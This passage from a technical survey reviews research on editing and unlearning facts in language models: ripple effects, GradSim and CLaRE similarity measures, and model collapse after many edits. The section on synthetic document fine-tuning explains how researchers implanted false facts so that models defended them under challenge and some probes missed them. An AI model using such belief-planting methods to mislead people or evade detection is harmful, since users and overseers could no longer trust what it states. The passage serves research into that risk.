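2. Ask the language model whether each rule holds generally, and keep those it accepts.
3. When an edit changes someone's father, apply the rule and ask the model who the new father's spouse is.
4. Write the new father and the new mother into the model together.

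The table compares MEMIT on Llama 3 8B with and without these extra edits. "Multi-step questions" combines the two compositionality criteria.

| RippleEdits, popular subjects | Original fact only | With implied facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 99.8 | 90.0 |
| Logical generalization | 18.6 | 58.7 |
| Multi-step questions | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| Subject aliasing | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Relation specificity | 38.0 | 41.9 |
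| Preservation | 31.2 | 37.0 |

ChainEdit tripled the score for logical generalization but barely improved the scores for multi-step questions and relation specificity. Editing the likely consequences one by one helps the model with only those consequences, not with combining the new fact with others. Some of the gain may come from shared assumptions, since both ChainEdit and the RippleEdits answer key derive new facts from rules about the same relations. These rules have exceptions. A father's spouse may be a stepmother rather than the mother, and ChainEdit's example of deriving nationality from birthplace fails for many people.

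A model can also fail a question because it has the linking fact wrong, as with Messi's league. Dong and colleagues propose dropping such questions, replacing the expected answer with the one that follows from the model's version of the linking fact, or stating the missing fact in the prompt. The filter in RippleEdits was meant to remove such cases, but it covers the questions only with their Wikidata answers. Replacing the expected answer would keep more questions in the test.

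Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), which *Revisiting Ripple Effects* introduced in 2026, has the highest recent RippleEdits scores. Like ChainEdit, it edits implied facts along with the original one. It chooses the new values for all of them together, limits the changes most likely to disturb protected facts, and skips edits that it predicts will fail. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical generalization, 58.2% on multi-step questions and 72.4% on relation specificity.

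These scores overstate the advance over 2023 because every method in the comparison received the implied facts as well as the original one. Under these conditions, MEMIT scored 58.3% on logical generalization, almost the same as its 58.7% with ChainEdit and far above its 18.6% when it received only the original fact. JNO itself added another 14 points, but more than a quarter of the logical consequences were still wrong, even though the editor had been given a set of implied facts to write.

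The gap remains for weight edits that receive only the new fact. MEMIT's 18.6% on Llama 3 is well within the range of scores for popular subjects in 2023, and ROME's result on UniEdit is no better than the unedited model's. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also describes existing methods as generally struggling with ripple effects in multi-step questions. The gap is much smaller when the editor receives the consequences or the prompt contains the new fact. The newest UniEdit, ChainEdit and JNO scores all come from models with at most eight billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how edits would spread in the much larger models that companies now deploy.

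### Training on documents about the new fact

A fact that a model learns in ordinary training appears in many documents, often alongside its causes and consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether imitating this pattern would implant a false fact more deeply than a single edit. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, begins with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model then writes news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world, and the researchers fine-tune the target model on them.

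The long description also settles some questions that a triple leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same, and the description can specify which.

They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Type of fact | Example |
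|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier event, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

They compared three ways of implanting each fact. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the model with AlphaEdit. For document training, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

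Slocum and colleagues tested whether a false fact spread much further than two steps in a knowledge graph. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers left out responses too ambiguous to classify.

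Prompting and document training both made the model's answers to these indirect questions reflect the implanted facts, although they worked less well for egregious facts. The false law of gravity even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without making the model's other answers consistent with it.

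When challenged, prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while models trained on documents usually defended it. Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find errors in a text based on the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to reason made almost no difference.

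Document training was less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. After training on the inverse cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Testing with only one of these prompts would have given a misleading picture of what the model had learned.

Slocum and colleagues also looked for differences inside the models using linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most facts implanted by prompting or document training as true. The researchers then trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These identified most of the falsehoods but missed all the document-trained facts about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier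 events. Even if a probe can separate an implanted fact from true statements, that doesn't mean the model disbelieves the fact, because the probe may be detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words for surprise.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit, which is designed for facts with a clear subject and object. "The usual temperature for baking cakes" fits that format less well than "the Louvre". Document training also has an advantage similar to ChainEdit's, because the description of the false world includes some of the fact's consequences. The bakery budget may be far enough from the documents to require inference, but the test can't fully separate inference from recall. Document variety seems to matter, since training on varied documents spread the facts better than training on paraphrases of the description.

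Wider spread also brought a locality problem. In early versions, the model mentioned the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in web pages and starting every synthetic document with a marker that the model did not learn to produce. But their three main measures (spread, resistance to challenge and internal representation) don't test whether nearby facts stayed intact. A model that applies the new cake temperature to oven code and bakery budgets might also give the wrong temperature for baking bread or roasting chicken.

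## Tracing and predicting how far a change reaches

To measure how far a change spreads, a tester can order questions by their distance from the change and plot how much the model's answers shift at each distance.

### Plotting change against distance

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) drew such curves in *RippleBench* for unlearning, which is training a model to lose some of its knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Developers usually check unlearning with a forget set, which the model should now fail, and a retain set, which it should still pass. The retain set is often a general exam such as MMLU, so neither set covers the topics in between. For example, unlearning anthrax might also make a model worse at answering questions about flu or vaccines.

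Rinberg and colleagues use "ripple effect" for any unintended change to related knowledge, whether or not that knowledge is logically connected to the target. Cohen and colleagues had used the term for changes that should happen.

The curve needs two definitions. Let $U(\theta, c)$ be a score for how well model $\theta$ knows concept $c$, such as its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about $c$. The knowledge-delta is the loss between the original model $\theta$ and the changed model $\theta'$:

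$$\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c) = U(\theta,c) - U(\theta',c)$$

The ripple function averages this loss over all concepts $c'$ at distance $x$ from the target $c$:

$$\mathcal{R}_c(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c' \,:\, d(c,c') = x}\left[\Delta_U(\theta,\theta')(c')\right]$$

Suppose unlearning anthrax lowers accuracy from 80% to 50% on topics at distance 1 and from 80% to 76% on topics at distance 300. Then $\mathcal{R}(1)$ is 0.30 and $\mathcal{R}(300)$ is 0.04.

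A program builds the questions in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 names the Wikipedia topic behind each of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to bioweapons. A question about how anthrax produces its toxin becomes *Bacillus anthracis*. This gives 584 seed topics.
2. A search tool called WikiRAG turns every article in English Wikipedia into a vector and lists the 1,000 articles nearest to each seed. The distance is either an article's place in that list or the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
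3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them, for a total of 352,961.

For influenza B virus, the first ten places include influenza A virus, places 50 to 100 include rhinovirus, and places 250 to 500 include herd immunity. Articles beyond place 500 are unrelated, such as one on the database software Berkeley DB. The exact order is less reliable. For example, the nearest article to the herbicide Agent Orange is a rock album of the same name. Crowd workers picked the same topic as the search tool 85% to 97% of the time when one candidate was in the top ten and the other was far away, but only about half the time when both were far away.

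Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell most near the target under every method and recovered with distance under nearly all of them. The recovery was smooth for ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier work had scored the same methods on MMLU and reported only minimal harm.

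The curves also seem to depend more on the method than on the model. ELM produced nearly the same curve on Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. There is much less evidence for the other methods, since RMU was tested on only one model besides Llama 3 and the remaining six were tested on Llama 3 alone. The results depend on when training stops, too, because accuracy fell steadily during RMU training but dropped sharply and then partly recovered during ELM training.

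The losses at long distances may be overstated. Each method unlearned the whole subject at once, but the curve measures distance from one seed topic at a time. An article could be 400th on the list for anthrax and third on the list for smallpox, and its questions would count at both distances. On average, each question counts at about eight distances. Damage caused by closeness to smallpox can therefore look like damage far from anthrax. Counting each article only at its smallest distance would avoid this. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option but did not use it.

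Accuracy also fell much further on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about their closest neighbors. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave most of the underlying concept intact. But part of the gap may come from uneven answer positions in the generated questions, where the right answer is C 44% of the time and B 38% of the time. A model that had lost all its knowledge and always chose C would score 44% on them, compared with 25% on a test with evenly spread answers. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this bias can't affect the knowledge-delta because both models answer the same questions, but that holds only if both models guess in the same way. Shuffling the options would show how much of the gap comes from this bias.

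### General and specific facts

A single number for distance ignores direction, which matters because changing a general fact should affect the specific facts that depend on it, while changing a specific fact should mostly leave the general ones unchanged. To test this, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, sorted questions into three levels. For example, "What is the DNA double helix?" is at the top level, a question about its effect on molecular biology is in the middle, and one about its influence on forensic science is at the bottom. They applied the editor AlphaEdit and the unlearning method ReLearn at each level to 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, using 1 to 10,000 training examples.

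Editing tended to change too much around the target, while unlearning tended to change too little. When GPT-4o judged answers to open-ended questions, the over-spreading rate was 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, and the incomplete-forgetting rate was 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning.

*KnowledgeSmith*'s results on direction are hard to use. According to its introduction, over-spreading is worst at the higher levels, but according to its results section, it is worst at the lower ones. The plotted accuracies for the three levels are also between 20% and 24%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The contrast between AlphaEdit and ReLearn is still usable, and it fits the RippleBench finding that spread depends on the method.

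### Distance in a knowledge graph

For single facts, the obvious measure of distance is the number of steps in a knowledge graph, the measure used to choose questions in RippleEdits. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, tested whether unintended damage follows that distance. They took 30,319 triples from a large knowledge graph, edited some of them in GPT-2 XL and measured the change in perplexity on the others. The perplexity of a text of $t$ tokens is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$, and it rises when the model assigns a true sentence a lower probability.

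They measured distance in two graphs. One links facts that share a person, place or thing, and the other links facts that the model represents with similar vectors. The table gives the average rise in perplexity for two of their cases.

| Edits | Graph | One step away | Two steps away | Not connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 1 edit | Knowledge graph | 5.8 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 edit | Similarity graph | 11.0 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
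| MEND, 200 scattered edits | Knowledge graph | 428 | 341 | 150 |
| MEND, 200 scattered edits | Similarity graph | 391 | 281 | 443 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that damage has no consistent relation to distance in the knowledge graph and that it follows the similarity graph more closely. The single fine-tuning edit fits this conclusion. The results after 200 MEND edits contradict it, because damage fell with distance in the knowledge graph and was greatest for facts with no connection in the similarity graph. But by then the edited model was generating repetitive nonsense, so these results reflect the model's general breakdown more than the reach of any one edit. The useful evidence comes from single edits to one small model, where the differences are modest.

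One possible repair is to edit the most affected facts back to their old values. Restoring five facts lowered perplexity overall, but restoring ten raised it slightly, because the repairs are also edits and cause their own disturbances.

### Comparing gradients

If similarity inside the model matters more than links between facts, it should be possible to predict an edit's reach before making it. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure called GradSim. The gradient of an answer's probability has one entry for each weight in the model, giving how much the probability would change if that weight increased slightly. GradSim is the cosine similarity between the gradients for two facts $x$ and $y$, with questions $q_x, q_y$ and answers $a_x, a_y$:

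$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

For example, $x$ could be Leonardo DiCaprio's American citizenship and $y$ the fact that he speaks English. A high value means the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way.

For a very small training step, the link between GradSim and spread is a matter of calculus. If the step moves the weights by $\eta\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x)$, then the probability of $a_y$ changes by about

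$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)$$

which is GradSim multiplied by $\eta$ and the lengths of the two gradients. But ROME and MEMIT make one large change in selected layers, and they aim at a new answer, whereas GradSim uses the old ones. Whether it predicts the spread of their edits therefore has to be tested.

Qin and colleagues tested both editors on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with questions from RippleEdits. They measured success by the share of 50 sampled answers that contained the right answer, and by how much the edit raised that answer's log-probability. On facts that should change, GradSim's correlation with success was as high as 0.85.

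That maximum may overstate how well GradSim predicts. The data form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to edits that worked and edits that failed. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either of them.

GradSim is more convincing as an explanation of three kinds of error, all of which appear when DiCaprio's citizenship changes to Syrian:

- **Negation.** The edited model completes "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences are very similar, so an edit to one carries over to the other.
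- **The new answer in the wrong place.** When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the model answers "Syria". For the language question, "Syria" has a much higher gradient similarity to the edit than the expected answer, "Arabic", does. (Whether a new citizenship should change anyone's language is as doubtful here as it was for Rome.)
- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a model that handles both Chinese and English, an edit made in one language often failed in the other. The gradient similarity between the two versions of a fact was close to zero.

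GradSim did not predict changes in facts that should stay the same. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability on relation specificity and preservation, the two RippleEdits criteria that test these facts. They take this as a sign that GradSim is specific to wanted changes. But an edit to the weights is not restricted to the facts it is meant to change. If an edit changes some facts because they share weights with it, it should also change facts that were meant to stay the same when they share weights with it.

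### Comparing hidden states

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested facts that should stay the same and found a strong relation. They too use "ripple effects" to mean unintended changes. Their measure, CLaRE, needs no gradients. It runs each prompt through the model up to the last of the layers believed to store facts (layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3) and takes the hidden state at the final token of the subject's name. The CLaRE score for two facts is the cosine similarity between their hidden states.

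CLaRE is about 2.7 times as fast as GradSim, and for Llama 3 it stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. Its speed and smaller storage made it practical to compare 11,427 facts with one another.

For each of three models, Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs of facts, each with one fact to edit and one control fact. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two other editors. They then ranked the pairs by similarity and by how much the control fact changed, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. Each range in the table covers the five editors.

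| Model | Measure of change | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | log-probability of the answer | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | scores for all tokens | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
| GPT-J | log-probability of the answer | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| GPT-J | scores for all tokens | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | log-probability of the answer | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | scores for all tokens | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

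Even GradSim has a moderate correlation here, though Qin and colleagues found none for facts that should stay the same. The difference may come from how each group measured change. Baser and colleagues ignored its direction, while Qin and colleagues counted rises in log-probability as positive and falls as negative. If an edit makes some similar facts more likely and others less likely, Qin and colleagues' measure would show no trend even though similar facts change more than dissimilar ones.

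CLaRE's correlations are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen pairs of facts, because Baser and colleagues picked pairs that cover a wide range of changes under AlphaEdit. Most pairs in the full collection have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, and Baser and colleagues report that control facts hardly change when similarity is below about 0.7, so a random sample would have little variation to predict. The paper also reports inconsistent correlations for AlphaEdit on Llama 3. The main results give a correlation of 0.88 with the change in token scores, but the analysis by layer gives 0.65 for what it describes as the same pairs.

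Above a similarity of 0.7, changes become larger and more variable. After an edit that changed Denmark's capital to London, GPT-2 XL's log-probability for Stockholm as the capital of Sweden changed by only 0.07, despite a similarity of 0.88. Baser and colleagues list this among several pairs that were similar but barely affected, though some of the others changed more than that description suggests. After an edit to Germany's official language, for example, the log-probability of Poland's changed by 1.43, which means that the probability rose or fell about fourfold.

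It is also unclear whether some of CLaRE's similarity comes from the prompt wording that precedes the subject. In GPT-J, the fact about Kate Winslet's citizenship has a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. Its prompt begins "The name of the country of citizenship of", and the 11,427 facts share just 212 prompt formats.

Words after the subject don't affect the CLaRE score. "The Louvre is in" and "The Louvre was designed by" produce the same hidden state at "Louvre", so their CLaRE score is exactly 1. This fits the leak described earlier, in which any mention of the Louvre brought up Rome. It also means CLaRE can't distinguish a fact about the Louvre that should change from one that shouldn't.

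### Wanted and unwanted changes together

Wanted and unwanted changes come from the same update to the weights, so reducing one may reduce the other. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* measures both around each edit. In these GPT-J results, each editor received only the original edit. PMET is related to MEMIT, and GLAME uses a knowledge graph to help an edit spread.

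| Editor | Facts that should change and did | Facts that should have stayed and changed |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

Among the first four editors, the one that spread its edits furthest also did the most damage. GLAME had the best result in both columns, so an editor can spread its edits further without doing more damage.

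To look for causes, the study divided the edits into thirds by each of three properties of the model before editing. The first was the cosine similarity between the key of the edited fact (the vector that enters the edited layer) and the keys of nearby facts. Damage rose steadily with this similarity. Wanted changes were most frequent at moderate similarity and could become rarer at high similarity, when nearby facts needed different new answers. The second property, gradient similarity, went with more wanted changes under most editors and was only weakly related to damage, much as Qin and colleagues had found. The third was how tightly the keys of the protected facts cluster. Protected facts in tighter clusters were damaged more, with no comparable gain in wanted changes.

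For the edited layer itself, the link between similar keys and damage is provable. Let $k$ be the key of the edited fact and $k_n$ the key of a fact to protect. The edit must shift the layer's output for $k$ by some vector $r$, so $\Delta k = r$, and protecting the other fact perfectly requires $\Delta k_n = 0$. The update $\Delta$ can then act only on the part of $k$ that is at right angles to $k_n$. If $d$ is the absolute cosine similarity between the two keys, that part has length $\|k\|\sqrt{1-d^2}$. With a limit $B$ on how much $\Delta$ can stretch any vector, it follows that

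$$\|r\| \le B\,\|k\|\sqrt{1-d^2}$$

At a similarity of 0.9, the square root is 0.44, so an update of a given strength can produce less than half the change it could if the keys were unrelated. The editor must accept a weaker edit, use a stronger update that may disturb other facts, or let the protected fact change.

JNO, the editor that the study builds on this analysis, penalizes large shifts, and more heavily when an edited key is similar to a protected one. A separate penalty keeps the new values for related facts from moving too far apart. Removing each penalty in turn on Llama 3 shows how far the two problems can be separated:

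| Version of JNO | Logical generalization | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| Without the penalty on large shifts | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| Without the penalty on separation | 61.2 | 68.3 |

Each penalty mainly affects one side. But this experiment doesn't test whether the first penalty works because of key similarity. The penalty is $(1+d_i)\|r_i\|^2$, where $d_i$ is the highest similarity between edited key $i$ and any protected key. Since $d_i$ is at most 1, similarity can at most double the weight, and any penalty on large shifts might protect other facts nearly as well.

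### Similarity or logic

Where an edit lands seems to depend on similarity inside the model rather than on logic. The most telling cases are those where the two predict different results. "Is not a citizen of" should logically get a different answer from "is a citizen of", but the gradients are similar and the edit carries over. A fact should also be the same in Chinese and English, yet an edit often fails to carry over between the two languages, where the gradients are nearly unrelated.

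Most of the other evidence can't separate the two explanations. Messi's club and Messi's league are logically connected, and a model has probably also learned them from many of the same texts. Similarity and spread could therefore be correlated across such pairs even if similarity had no effect of its own. Qin and colleagues and Baser and colleagues both state that their results are correlational, and the grouping into thirds in the study of JNO has the same limitation. The proof about keys establishes a cause, but only within one layer. Later layers can amplify or cancel a disturbance, as the Stockholm example suggests.

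Similarity may also determine only how much a fact changes, not what the new answer is. CLaRE's measures of change would be large whether the edited model answered a question about language with "Arabic" or with "Syria". A fact can change correctly only if the model has a source for the new answer. ChainEdit improved logical generalization by writing in the implied facts separately, which suggests that the original edit had not supplied them.

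The explanation also covers only changes to weights. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged but can still spread a new fact, because the model can combine the statement in its prompt with facts learned in training. For changes to activations, the similarity between two steering directions is a poor guide to steering's side effects.

A direct test would vary similarity and logical dependence separately, in an artificial world like the one Hase and colleagues built. Researchers could make some pairs of facts logically dependent but keep them in separate documents, and make other pairs independent but always mention them together. After training, they would check that the independent pairs had more similar gradients and hidden states, then edit one fact in each pair. If the other fact changed more in the independent pairs than in the dependent ones, similarity would be the better explanation.

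## Checking long answers, many edits and general ability

Most editing tests check only a few words of output, often after a single edit. In everyday use, a model has to write whole answers, may need thousands of corrections, and has to keep its other abilities, such as arithmetic and coding. Researchers who tested edited models under these conditions found failures that short prompts had not revealed.

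### Letting the model write its own answer

Token accuracy, the usual zsRE score, relies on teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while scoring the next one. A model can therefore get credit for completing an answer it would never have started, as in the "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" example. Scoring also stops at the end of the stored answer, so anything the model would have added after that doesn't affect the score.

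Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this inflates success. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections, and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. The edited model then received each question with a short instruction, wrote its answer without help, and stopped at a stop marker such as a period or line break. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer was correct. On Llama 2, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, whereas earlier protocols typically gave about 96%. Realistic scoring also lowered average success on zsRE from 96% to 44% and on CounterFact from 97% to 56%, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

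To find the cause, they changed the old protocol one part at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of this table also includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
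| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Answer runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Yang and colleagues say that tests miss errors because they use teacher forcing and cut answers off at the length of the stored answer. For every method except GRACE, cutting answers off hid more errors than teacher forcing did. Without the instruction, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score by less than 2 points, while letting its answers run past the stored length lowered it by 48.

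The edited models often gave the right answer and then continued generating text. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times in response to a question about who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. Another model's answer was that April Fools' Day, which ends at noon on April 1, "ends at noon on April 2nd". Under the judge's instructions, a repeated answer counts as incorrect, so 38.5% understates how often the edits put the right fact into the model. Repetition is still a defect for users, but counting it separately from wrong facts would be more informative.

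Locality also looked worse in generated answers. After single FT-M edits to Llama 3, the score on unrelated questions was 92% under the old protocol and 61% under the realistic one. For ROME, the scores were 98% and 92%.

An edit can also fail to carry over from questions to ordinary sentences. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL to answer "1904" when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth. Given "Martha Neumark was born on", the edited model continued with a date in 1869. About 70% of successful zsRE edits failed to carry over in this way.

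### Edits that are whole passages

Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, tested edits whose new answer is a passage of free text, too long for a triple. They built locality tests from related Wikipedia passages, random Wikipedia passages and short factual questions, and compared the edited model's output with the unedited model's.

Single edits with all seven methods substantially changed the output of Llama 3 8B. On one of the two test sets, similarity in meaning to the original output fell from 100 to between 78 and 86, and overlap in wording fell to between 48 and 63. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU fell by less than two points, so a multiple-choice exam can miss large changes in what a model writes. Some of these changes are harmless, because one different word early in an answer can lead to a different but equally correct passage. Someone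 would still have to check the facts to identify the damage.

AlphaEdit barely taught the model the passages. It raised wording overlap with the new answers only from 24 to 27, while the best fine-tuning method reached almost 100. AlphaEdit also changed the wording of responses to unrelated prompts the least, probably because its edits were so weak. Earlier studies had found fine-tuning poor at this task, but some had trained the model on only the final token of the answer. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, training on every token raised wording overlap from 12 to almost 100.

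### When one edit breaks a model

A single edit can also damage the whole model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to apply each CounterFact edit separately to the original model. Some edits made the model collapse, meaning that it lost most of its ability on many tasks. They found 77 such edits for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. In the worst case for GPT-J, accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 75% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero.

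Running such tests after every edit would take too long, so they used perplexity on ordinary text as a quick way to detect collapse. The unedited models had perplexities between 37 and 68, and they counted anything above 1,000 as collapse. To check this method, they made 23 versions of each model with different perplexities and found that task scores generally fell as perplexity rose. Fifty sentences were enough to measure perplexity for most of the work.

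Two edits to GPT-2 XL illustrate why locality scores had missed the problem:

| Edit | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of Motion: Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Location of Vanderbilt University: Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68 | 70.8% |

The model with perfect locality had collapsed, while the one with zero locality was as capable as before editing. Collapse is also rare enough that it does not show up in an average over thousands of edits.

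In the two GPT models, the subject of most harmful edits was a common single word at the start of the prompt. The original ROME code computed keys inconsistently, and Yang and colleagues switched to a corrected version, R-ROME, for their 2025 study. Some of these collapses may therefore come from the code and not from ROME's basic approach.

Methods other than ROME also had this problem. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editors on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization and dialogue. A single edit with KN, which changes individual neurons linked to a fact, cut the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on all eight. Three of the tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Scores near zero suggest that the model no longer gave usable answers.

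### Damage that builds up

Edits that are harmless individually can do damage together. Gu and colleagues measured how far ROME moved the weights it edits in GPT-2 XL. After one edit, 10% of those weights had changed by more than 17% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 52% had. Performance on the eight tasks fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of each update with the largest relative changes and discards the rest. It retained more than 94% of editing performance and reduced the damage on most tasks, though not on sentiment analysis.

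Gupta and colleagues made up to 2,000 successive CounterFact edits and found two phases of decline. At first, the model slowly forgot earlier edits, and its neighborhood score declined slightly. Every edit concerned a different subject, so forgetting an earlier one is itself a locality failure. Then a sudden breakdown erased most earlier edits, and further edits stopped working. With ROME, the breakdown came after 100 to 1,000 edits, and performance on ordinary language tasks also collapsed. With MEMIT on GPT-J, the breakdown came after about 1,400 edits.

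A single bad edit caused ROME's breakdown. The same edit also disabled an untouched model, moving the edited layer about 400 times as far as a normal edit did. MEMIT's breakdown depended on the earlier edits, since the edit that triggered it did not cause the same damage when applied to an untouched model.

The results of successive edits are even worse under realistic scoring. In the 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, the average success rate across methods and models was 9.3% after 1,000 QAEdit edits made one at a time. On Llama 3, ROME and MEMIT scored about zero on both the edits and unrelated questions. FT-M kept 23% of the edits but only 0.4% of the unrelated answers, while GRACE kept every unrelated answer but only 2% of the edits.

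A low final score could mean that the model lost its early edits or that later edits failed. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these cases by comparing the earliest and latest quarters of the edits. With fine-tuning methods, the latest edits scored much higher, so the model had lost the early ones. With WISE, both groups scored low, which suggests that the edits interfered with one another. Accuracy had already dropped sharply after 50 edits under every method.

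### What newer editors repaired

AlphaEdit delayed the breakdown. In their reproduction study, Suresh and Hariharan used it to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in batches of 100. The edits still succeeded on 99.8% of edit prompts and 96% of rephrasings, whereas MEMIT had failed after far fewer edits when they were made one at a time. The larger batches may explain some of that difference.

At 5,000 edits, the efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores on four models were all between 46% and 52%, close to chance. GPT-J's efficacy was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether that recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's general abilities had not recovered by 10,000 edits. Its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and it had become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

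They also found that edited models whose probability scores matched the published ones generated incoherent text. Fixing one fault in the text-generation code didn't solve this. The cause could be another fault in the code or the editing itself. AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are built differently.

AlphaEdit protects other keys only approximately because it relies on a finite sample of them (*FedAlphaEdit*, 2026). *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the resulting disturbance over 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 and found that it kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's.

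The choice of sample matters too. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B with the usual Wikipedia sample. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell to 10.9%, while scores on encyclopedic knowledge stayed near their original level. Wikipedia contains little math or code, so the sample left the directions those skills use unprotected. Standard locality prompts cover facts like the edited ones, so they can't detect this loss. When Kwon and colleagues instead sampled text the model had generated, with each passage starting from one random token, GSM8K accuracy after the same number of edits was 79.9%.

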